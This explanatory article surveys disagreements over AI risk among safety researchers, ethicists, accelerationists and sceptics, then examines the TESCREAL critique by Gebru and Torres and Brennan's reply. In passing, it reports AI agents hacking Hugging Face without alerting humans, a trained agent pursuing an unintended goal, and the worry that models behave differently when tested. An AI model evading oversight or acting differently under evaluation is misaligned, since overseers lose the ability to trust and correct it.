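# Cultural divides over AI risk in the tech industry and between countries, and the TESCREAL critique

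## Who is arguing about AI risk, and what they mean by it

In the 2020s, the engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the investors who fund them, the academics who criticise them and the governments that regulate them began to argue openly about the dangers of AI. They disagree about how large the dangers are and which matter most. Many also attribute their opponents' alarm or calm to culture, money or belief. In one of the best-known explanations of this kind, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and much of the fear of it, come from one family of ideologies. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism.

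AGI means, roughly, a system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as systems that do better scientific and engineering research than the best human scientists. Earlier surveys had found that experts' answers shift with the definition.

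Much of the dispute is about framing, or the choice of which danger, cause and remedy to put first when describing a problem. Two people can frame a problem differently without either getting a fact wrong.

### What "AI risk" covers

Present harms are the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, labour abuse and false information. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. It overlaps with present harms, since criminals already run scams with AI, but it also includes worse harms that may come. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, some nominated by governments. It reports that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that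 the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things: a system capable of undermining its overseers, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts how groups of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face that summer without alerting any human. The incident does not meet the February assessment's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but it made the worry easier to explain.

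An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Losing control of AI is one way this could happen, and an engineered pandemic could be another. Experts disagree sharply about the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio and colleagues describe some who find it plausible and others who expect that AI will never acquire the needed abilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

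The choice of which risks to cover can also frame the debate, even when nobody is arguing. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that scientific understanding is weakest there and other bodies cover the rest. This division of labour is defensible, but a minister who took the 2026 edition for a complete list of AI's dangers would find no section on discrimination.

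A company might use one chatbot both to screen job applications and to write and run code on its servers. One observer asks whether the chatbot marks down applicants from groups that past managers also turned away, whether rejected applicants can learn the reason and appeal, and who consented to the use of its training data. A second observer asks what passwords the chatbot has, whether it could start new servers on its own, and whether it behaves the same way when it can tell that someone is testing it. Both describe the software accurately, but they will want different repairs. If the company has money for only one, they have reason to argue over which it should choose.

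Researchers divide along much the same line. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that both fields study systems whose workings nobody can follow. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether an automated decision comes with an explanation that the person it affects can act on. Safety researchers mostly look inside the model to monitor and control what it does.

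### The main groups

The AI safety field consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on preventing catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. Their central fear is a system that is more capable than people and pursues goals nobody intended. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from scoring well on its objective without doing the job, or how people can supervise work too complex for them to check. Members of the field want more of this research and tests of dangerous capabilities, and many also want regulation or slower AI development. They work in AI companies, universities and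 research institutes, with long-standing centres in Berkeley and Oxford.

Some of the field's ideas and money come from movements that outsiders often confuse. The rationalist community is the network around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, whose members care about sound reasoning and AI risk. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish guide to Silicon Valley's factions, Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009 as a blog on cognitive biases and statistics. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. It began in Oxford at about the same time, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill built on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that anyone who can prevent suffering has a duty to do so. Its early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure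 philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Longtermism, which grew up within effective altruism, is the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral concern. On this view, if future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction may save more lives than any other cause.

Even careful guides classify the same people differently. Xataka presents Yudkowsky as the founder of rationalism, while Texas Public Radio lists him among the effective altruists. It distinguishes effective altruists, who fund safety work, from "safetyists", who do it.

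AI ethics researchers and advocates work mainly on present harms, power and accountability, drawing on critical theory and the social study of science. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that the field, like AI safety, took shape from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to put AI systems to practical use. Its members fear that AI repeats old injustices on a larger scale and that a few companies are gathering power nobody can check. They want legal responsibility for harm, a say for affected communities, and firm regulation. They meet at two academic conferences founded in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society. Gebru, one of the field's best-known members, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Many in the field argue that talk of extinction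 draws attention or resources away from present harms (the "distraction claim"). Some in AI safety reply that the two concerns do not compete.

Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible, with few or no restrictions. The view has spread among some technology investors and founders since 2022, when anonymous accounts on X launched "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as a parody of effective altruism. They argue that any delay in progress leads to deaths that technology would have prevented, that burdensome rules protect the large firms that can afford them, and that a slower United States would let China take the lead. Their base is Silicon Valley, especially venture capital, and prominent voices include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* observes that people in this camp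 also make their fortunes from the technology's success.

Another group doubts that AGI is near, or that its arrival would change everything at once. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the most prominent people warning about AI, has for years called their warnings overblown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the label of sceptics. They expect profound but slow effects, because laws, institutions and habits take time to change even when the technology advances quickly. They worry about unforeseen side effects and institutions too rigid to respond, and they want policy to concentrate on how people deploy AI and on society's capacity to absorb shocks.

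### Why two poles mislead

Newspapers often reduce the debate to two camps, one worried about AI's present harms and the other about future catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), an essay that first appeared in 2023, disputes this division. In the stereotypes it describes, the ethics person sees social problems and dismisses the excitement about AI as hype, while the safety person sees a technical problem, believes the hype and follows longtermism. The essay points out that the underlying questions are separate, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies threatens democracy, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to download. A person's answers may correlate with a camp, but no answer determines the others. Open-source developers, security specialists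 and people outside rich countries often fit neither camp, and concern about uncontrollable AI exists on the political left and right.

Positions on AI risk do not always divide into neat camps. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, once a strategist for Donald Trump, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same conference to call for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and wanted to cut China off from American AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also mix positions. They reject the forecast of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all areas. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that they oppose aggressive laws against catastrophic risk, but that their argument leaves room for laws on deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. They have also been drafting a joint statement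 with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes how superintelligent AI could bring human extinction by the mid-2030s.

The research literature looks more divided than the people in it. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of links between co-authors joined people in the same category. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that touched both fields. That second figure probably overstates the overlap, because the method counts keywords and a single borrowed term can make a paper "mixed". Open hostility is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of their papers as not engaging substantively with the other field, and only 32 papers as attacking it outright. Their exact counts are uncertain because an AI model sorted the papers, though the two researchers checked all the unusual cases by hand. The gap is large enough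 that sorting errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Field's survey is the best evidence that views on AI risk form two poles. The answers clustered into one view of AI as a controllable tool and another of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected AI systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. The sample is weak because the response rate was about 10% and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. The two views also overlap within the sample. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

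### Where a belief comes from, whether it is true, and what it does

The claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity raises three separate questions: where the speaker got the belief, whether it is true, and what happens because people say it. People who argue about AI risk very often make the mistake of answering one of these questions and claiming to have settled another.

Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on how AI systems develop and whether people can contain them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares pairs of opposing experts, including LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on extinction. Their disagreement rested on whether control can keep up with the technology and whether humanity would get a second chance after a failure. Those are forecasts, which evidence can change. The pair who argued about AI companions disagreed over what human connection is, which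 no forecast can settle.

Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies whether or not the danger is real, because it makes the product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and steers lawmakers towards rules that suit large firms. They are right to separate the effects of the talk from its truth, but the effects need their own evidence. They cite mostly commentary and journalism, which show that the talk could help firms but not how much it does. The distraction claim is also about effects, so it too could be right even if the danger of extinction were real.

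Judging a claim true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy, and it tempts people on every side. According to The Standard, accelerationists call their opponents a "cult" and a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. In the autumn of 2026, a journalist's essay in Talking Points Memo raised the question of origin in its headline, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* From the opposite direction, *ai is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Any of these descriptions could be accurate and the belief in question could still be correct. Refuting a belief requires arguing against its content, as *ai is not normal technology* goes on to do. Bristow and colleagues make the general point that a field with objectionable beginnings can develop in valuable directions, and a field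 with good beginnings can develop in objectionable ones.

Where a belief came from matters as evidence when the case for it is that many informed people hold it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the odds of some danger being real at 1 to 9, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. Warnings from five experts who reached their conclusions independently double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. If all five are repeating what they read on one website, they count as one witness, and the odds rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A warning that the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real doesn't change the odds, and neither does a reassurance from somebody whose income depends on people staying calm.

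The fear of losing control of machines is older than any of the movements above. Bengio and colleagues find it in the founders of computing Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, decades before LessWrong existed. Turing and Good worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War, so their views are not fully independent. Wiener is harder to place in the same circle.

Testimony matters less once a speaker produces something that others can check. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Other researchers can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on the politics of whoever ran it first.

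## The TESCREAL paper and the dispute over it

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after they began using the acronym in public. They had set out to write a narrower paper about how eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children, influences the pursuit of AGI. At a 2023 event, whose transcript Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explained that the same people kept turning up under several labels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, their standard example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a technological singularity, worked closely with the leading modern Cosmist, and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They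 said that repeating these affiliations for every person made the argument impossible to follow, so they coined one word for all seven movements.

Torres and Gebru came to the subject by different routes. Torres (2026) writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* of having been an active member of these movements from 2009 to 2019. At the Truthdig event, Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that had turned violent. Gebru was working in AI research as people she considered a fringe became the field's funders. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had come back from an effective altruism conference and told her that the keynote speaker, the investor Peter Thiel, had called AI the most important thing anyone could work on. She thought this was ridiculous,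 but at the time she could ignore it.

The label spread before the paper did. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that by June 2023 the Financial Times and Business Insider had used or investigated the label, and Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

### The argument in six steps

The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, contains most of the paper's reasoning. The summary below adds detail from the rest of the paper.

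1. Engineers can test a tool that has a defined purpose, because the purpose tells them what counts as failure. Nobody can test AGI in this way, since its builders want it to do everything.
2. Many organisations nevertheless treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and that needs an explanation.
3. The explanation is a bundle of seven movements that share founders, members, funders and a vision of a future in which "posthumans", beings far more capable than people, live in a technological utopia.
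4. The movements descend from British and American eugenics by way of transhumanism, which the biologist Julian Huxley popularised in 1957.
5. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movements. As a result, the systems they build harm marginalised groups, while talk of "safety" helps companies escape accountability.
6. Researchers should therefore give up on AGI and build well-scoped systems, meaning systems with a stated job that somebody can check.

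Gebru and Torres drew on writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025) that shares the paper's title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. This evidence can establish that a particular person wrote a sentence or paid for an institute, but not how many members of a movement agree with its founders.

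Gebru and Torres note that not everybody who works on AGI holds these views, and that some don't know how close they are to people who do. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest that ties most of its statements to a section of the paper, describes the claim as being about the people who set the race's goals and fund it.

### The seven movements

**Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits on intelligence, health and lifespan. Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle. Huxley wrote in 1957 that the species could transcend itself as a whole by taking control of heredity. The modern movement dates from the late 1980s, and its first organised group was the Extropians. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give the movement academic respectability.

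**Extropianism** began with the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988 and which closed in 2006. "Extropy" is a play on entropy, the physical measure of disorder, and refers to the opposite, growing intelligence, order and vitality. Extropians held that growth has no natural limit, that pessimism is self-fulfilling, and that free individuals and markets, not governments, should steer the future. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were active members in the 1990s. Another Extropian, Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991.

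**Singularitarianism** centres on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system good enough at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and AI soon far surpasses human abilities. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. In his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

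*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a separate history of AGI forecasting, supports part of this story. According to this history, the singularitarian movement went out of fashion but deeply influenced how technical experts think about AGI. The experts it describes disagree about when AGI will come and whether it will be a blessing, but they share assumptions about exponential progress and the direction of history. However, it traces the movement partly to observations about the exponential improvement of computer hardware, which have nothing to do with eugenics.

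**Cosmism**, in the modern form that Gebru and Torres mean, comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. The name goes back to Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century. Goertzel expected people to merge with machines, upload their minds, spread to the stars and eventually re-engineer space and time. He is also the clearest personal link between these movements and AGI. In 2007 he and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, a term suggested by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Gebru says she had expected only a subtle connection between AGI and eugenics, but Goertzel's stated aim of "transhuman AGI" persuaded her that it was direct.

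The link between cosmism and **Rationalism** is the weakest in the TESCREAL sequence. LessWrong, where Rationalism formed, opened a year before Goertzel's manifesto, and Yudkowsky came to the site from the Singularity Institute. Torres connects the two movements by arguing that if very clever people must do very clever things to bring about a utopia, somebody should work out how to think better. Rationalism's connection to singularitarianism is much firmer, because the people who run LessWrong say they are mainly motivated by making powerful AI turn out well.

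Torres describes **Effective Altruism** as what happens when rationalists stop optimising their reasoning and start optimising their morality. This fits poorly with the movement's origins in Peter Singer's ethics; rationalism influenced it but was not its only source. The Centre for Effective Altruism, founded in 2011, at first focused on global poverty. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, later ranked AI safety research and AI governance as top causes.

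**Longtermism** got its name in 2017, and in 2019 Hilary Greaves and MacAskill set out a strong version of it. They argued that people evaluating an action can often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. The reasoning depends on very large numbers. Bostrom has estimated that the part of the universe within reach could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital minds running on computers. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40, far too little to measure, would then save 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. If future people count equally and actions are judged by expected lives, almost nothing done for the living can compete. Torres thinks this explains longtermists' preoccupation with AGI, because they believe AGI will determine whether any of those people exist.

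### Testing a machine that should do everything

The people who want to build AGI don't agree on what it is. Globaia compares four definitions. OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted software with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. The entrepreneur Peter Voss had in mind a computer that matches the thinking of a smart, well-educated person in real time. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. An engineer could not write one set of tests for AGI that covered all four definitions.

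Gebru and Torres illustrate the problem with Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and perform other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. Galactica is an odd example of a system that nobody can test, because its job of writing accurate scientific text is easy to describe and the public quickly found that it failed. The episode is better evidence that Meta did not test the product enough before releasing it.

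Still, this is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. A system with no defined job would be just as hard to certify if nobody in Silicon Valley had ever heard of transhumanism. Tests of a general system can't be complete, but they can still be useful. A tester can find out whether a model helps a novice make a weapon without listing everything else the model might do. How reassuring such tests are depends on how much harm they miss, and only experience with these systems can reveal that.

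Some of the people Gebru and Torres criticise agree with them here. Yudkowsky believes nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't kill everyone, and wants an indefinite pause in AI research.

The ambition to build a thinking machine is older than any organised movement in the bundle, which weakens the claim that the pursuit of AGI needs a special explanation. In 1955 the researchers who launched the field of artificial intelligence proposed a workshop to work towards machines that could perform the most advanced kinds of human thought. Globaia includes the proposal in its own timeline, two years before Huxley's essay and 33 years before the Extropy Institute. The movements may still explain why the ambition revived. After repeated disappointments, respectable researchers avoided grand claims for decades, and the people who took them up again in the 2000s included Goertzel and Legg.

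Torres has since narrowed the claim in a similar way, writing in the 2026 article that AI companies began for ideological reasons and that profit became a significant motive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. On this account, the movements started the race, and money may be much of the reason it continues. Historians could check the claim about the companies' origins against letters, investor pitches and recruitment material from before 2022, to see what the founders told people when there was little profit to point to.

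### Whether the seven belong together

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's long reply in the magazine Asterisk, begins by conceding that the acronym is useful to outsiders because it identifies premises that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it has blood on their hands, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that will decide its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose views of government would seem nearly the same to a medieval peasant.

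Brennan denies that someone who holds one of the beliefs therefore holds the rest. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and Extropianism. Brennan accuses Torres of assuming that everyone who takes part in a conversation believes its premises.

Gebru had already made much the same distinction at the Truthdig event. She said that the first four letters of the acronym stand for transhumanist ideologies and that the "REAL" ones don't have to be transhumanist, though she added that longtermists seem very much like transhumanists. She saw a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven. Torres replied that transhumanists and effective altruists need not be utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, though many are. So the two inventors of the label agreed in public that it requires neither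 transhumanism nor utilitarianism.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh object more harshly, calling the label conspiracy-style analysis. The charge is only partly fair. A conspiracy theory needs hidden coordination, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on manifestos, mailing lists and donations that anyone can look up. But linking names in this way does invite exaggeration. Globaia's list of funding puts a $5.16 million grant from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's company xAI, when the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. The error is Globaia's, and it shows how redrawing a diagram can make a weak link look strong.

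Defenders of the label respond by pointing to people like Bostrom, who belongs to nearly all the groups, and Yudkowsky, who was an Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute and then founded LessWrong. These careers are good evidence that ideas could pass from one movement to the next, but poor evidence of what other members believe. In a made-up example, 10,000 people belong to at least one of the seven movements and 50 belong to five or more. A researcher who studies founders and donors could fill a long table with those 50, and the table would look the same whether the other 9,950 accepted the whole worldview or rejected most of it.

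R.U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, put the question to Torres in an interview titled *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* In the introduction, Sirius asks whether many people accept the whole bundle and announces a poll of readers and veterans of transhumanist culture. Readers who choose to answer a magazine's poll are a weak sample. A proper test would draw people at random from each movement, ask them about each central belief without using the movements' names, and put the same questions to other technology workers of similar age and education. If belief in an intelligence explosion and approval of mind uploading occurred together much more often inside the movements than outside them, the bundle would be real among ordinary members as well as founders.

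Even if the bundle passed that test, it would predict little about what people want governments to do. Torres divides it into accelerationists, who think AGI probably won't kill everyone, and "doomers", who think it probably will. Both groups share a picture of the good future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly identical visions of the future. But this shared vision doesn't help voters or legislators decide whether to pause the technology or speed it up, which is mostly what they want to know. It can explain why both sides think AGI is the most important subject there is.

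The TESCREAL bundle also doesn't easily explain why people outside it became alarmed about AI. Gebru says that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did not belong to it. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to his conversations with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and connects Hinton's position to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Both scientists may have adopted their alarm from people they knew, or they may have been persuaded by an argument they heard. Their social connections aren't enough to determine which. Interviews about which argument or experiment persuaded them, checked against what they wrote at the time, would be better evidence.

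### What longtermist arithmetic permits

Torres worries most about what people might do for the sake of 10^58 future lives. If someone believes that the end is paradise and that ends justify means, there is no obvious limit on what they would do to reach it. Torres points to Bostrom's reasoning that a tiny cut in extinction risk can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people, and to Yudkowsky's support for a treaty under which states could bomb data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as ripples on the great sea of life.

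Brennan replies that few people act on such reasoning. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of vast rewards always outweigh other considerations, anybody who promises a large enough reward can make you do anything. Brennan says that longtermist philosophers generally treat this as a paradox to escape, and that members of the movement talk of "getting off the crazy train" before the reasoning leads to an atrocity. People who work on AI risk generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, so they don't need the huge numbers to justify their work. Large funders in the movement divide their money between helping present and future people. Brennan also says that the community universally condemned the enormous fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a well-known effective altruist.

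Brennan is persuasive about how people in these movements have behaved so far, but much less so about how they will behave in the future. None of them has yet held the kind of power that Torres fears, and Brennan admits that nobody can name a principled point at which to stop following the doctrine's logic. A doctrine whose adherents rely on good sense to avoid its conclusions may be dangerous in an emergency, even if it is safe to discuss in a seminar. Torres has a harder case to make about the strikes on data centres. Brennan points out that every government with nuclear weapons accepts some risk of war for other goals, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research without explaining how anyone would enforce it.

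Brennan concludes that Torres can dismiss the movements wholesale only because Torres rejects technological progress. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and a halt or slowdown in technological innovation, and Brennan makes a good case that these policies would be terrible for premature babies and people who need ventilators. But the paper's claims about who founded what, and about whether anyone can test AGI, don't depend on whether Torres is right about growth.

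Brennan also explains the quarrel in two ways in the essay. At one point Brennan says it is about facts, since anybody who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about AI more than about the climate. At the end Brennan says it is entirely about what utopia should look like. The first account better fits the argument over AI research, and the second better fits the argument over posthumans.

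### The charge of eugenics

The word "eugenics" covers three claims here, each with different evidence: that the movements descend from eugenics, that their members now endorse something like it, and that the systems they build do discriminatory harm. In their survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, Bristow and colleagues report an even broader claim, that all the concerns of alignment researchers are rooted in eugenics. Gebru and Torres's own claim is narrower and concerns the framework that motivates much of the drive for AGI.

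**Descent.** The English scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people could breed a highly gifted race, and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany took it as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They see a second wave in genetic engineering and other new technologies meant to improve people within one generation instead of over many. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because Julian Huxley, who popularised the term, was a eugenicist.

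The Huxley link is solid, though writers sometimes embellish it. According to Globaia's data file, he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, a post he held from 1959 to 1962, but the file's own timeline dates his essay to 1957. Max More came more than three decades later. Historians could test how much Huxley influenced him by tracing which authors the early Extropians read and cited. Singularitarianism also drew on computing, and effective altruism on Singer's arguments about poverty. Galton also helped found modern statistics, but statisticians who calculate correlations aren't practising eugenics.

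Torres says it is uncontroversial to class transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", in which parents and individuals choose enhancements that the state once imposed. Transhumanists today openly favour genetic enhancement, so this claim is easy to support. The dispute is over whether choice removes what was wrong with state-imposed eugenics. Torres argues that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. That is a prediction about social pressure, and countries that already let parents select embryos could provide evidence on it.

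Gebru and Torres also claim that the old contempt for supposedly inferior people survives. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement racist. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence Torres and many others consider racist. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described a system the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out for rating people, which deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for IQs above 120.

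These items are serious, and anyone can check them against the original documents, but they are evidence of different things. Ranking races by intelligence is racism. A points system based on IQ is elitist and crude, but it includes no claim about heredity or race. Worry about dysgenic pressures, which appears in a founding text of the study of existential risk, comes closest to classical eugenics.

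The examples don't establish that such attitudes are pervasive. Torres remarked at the Truthdig event that once you start looking for them they pop up everywhere, but a researcher who collected only the cases that fit would get the same impression. To test the claim, coders who didn't know the source could rate a random sample of posts from LessWrong and effective altruist forums alongside posts from comparable communities, such as economists or software engineers. The result could go either way. Brennan's essay doesn't address the eugenics charge.

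Gebru and Torres draw their examples of discriminatory harm from how AI systems are built and used. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although large general models perform badly in those languages.

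The harms are well documented, but in the abstract Gebru and Torres attribute them to attitudes inherited from eugenics, which is much harder to show. Companies with no interest in posthumans also buy cheap labour and collect data carelessly. At the same event Gebru listed false arrests after face recognition misidentified people, and the use of AI against refugees at borders. Face-recognition systems have one defined job, and she and Torres want researchers to build systems of that kind. If narrow tools made for ordinary customers also do this sort of damage, the ideology of AGI can't be its only cause, and limiting a system's scope isn't enough to prevent it. A defined job still helps, because auditors can measure how often face recognition fails for each group of people, which they can't do for a system with no stated purpose.

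To separate the effects of ideology from those of commerce, researchers would need to compare AI companies whose founders came out of these movements with similar companies whose founders did not, looking at labour conditions, data checks and error rates across groups. Without that comparison, the recommendation to build well-scoped systems rests on the difficulty of testing and the cost of very large models, which are reasons worth considering without the eugenics argument.

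### Torres's replies and the claims of 2026

Torres has broadened the thesis since 2024. In the abstract of a later reference article, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots to eugenics and Russian Cosmism, and says that it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. According to the abstract, the worldview implies that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it. That describes some company founders well, but not Yudkowsky, whom Torres treats as a leading member and who wants AGI development to stop.

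*The Media Is Failing Us*, which Torres addressed to journalists on 2 November 2026, uses "TESCREAL" as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, which is a much broader claim than that it names a set of movements with members. Brennan notes that many people in the technology industry, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven movements. Torres can reasonably answer that people often hold a worldview without knowing its name, and Brennan's own comparison with liberal democracy supports the reply. But calling the worldview dominant is a claim about how many people hold it or how much power they have. The survey of technology workers described earlier would test the first, and a study of what company leaders have written would test the second.

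The article also says that every major AI company in the race to build superintelligence came directly out of the movement. The founders' histories give this claim real support. Legg and his co-founders got funding for DeepMind from Thiel after a 2010 conference on the singularity. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later founded xAI, has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Former OpenAI executives started Anthropic with large investments from effective altruists.

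"Every" is too strong, though, because Google and Meta existed long before they pursued AGI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and had hired Kurzweil, so Torres could argue that the movement entered Google from outside. Torres would need a different argument for Meta and the large Chinese developers. A table of each company, its founders and first investors, and their documented memberships before the company began could settle much of this, provided the criteria for "member" and "major company" were set first. Otherwise it is easy to count Musk as a member because he runs an AI company, and then to cite his company as evidence of the movement's influence.

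AI companies warn that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended, could kill everybody. Torres argues that one "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview would almost certainly end the biological human species too, because the worldview's goal is to replace people with posthumans. The article cites Musk's remark that humanity is a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. It also cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that superintelligence will let people radically modify their biology and even upload their minds within 3 to 8 years.

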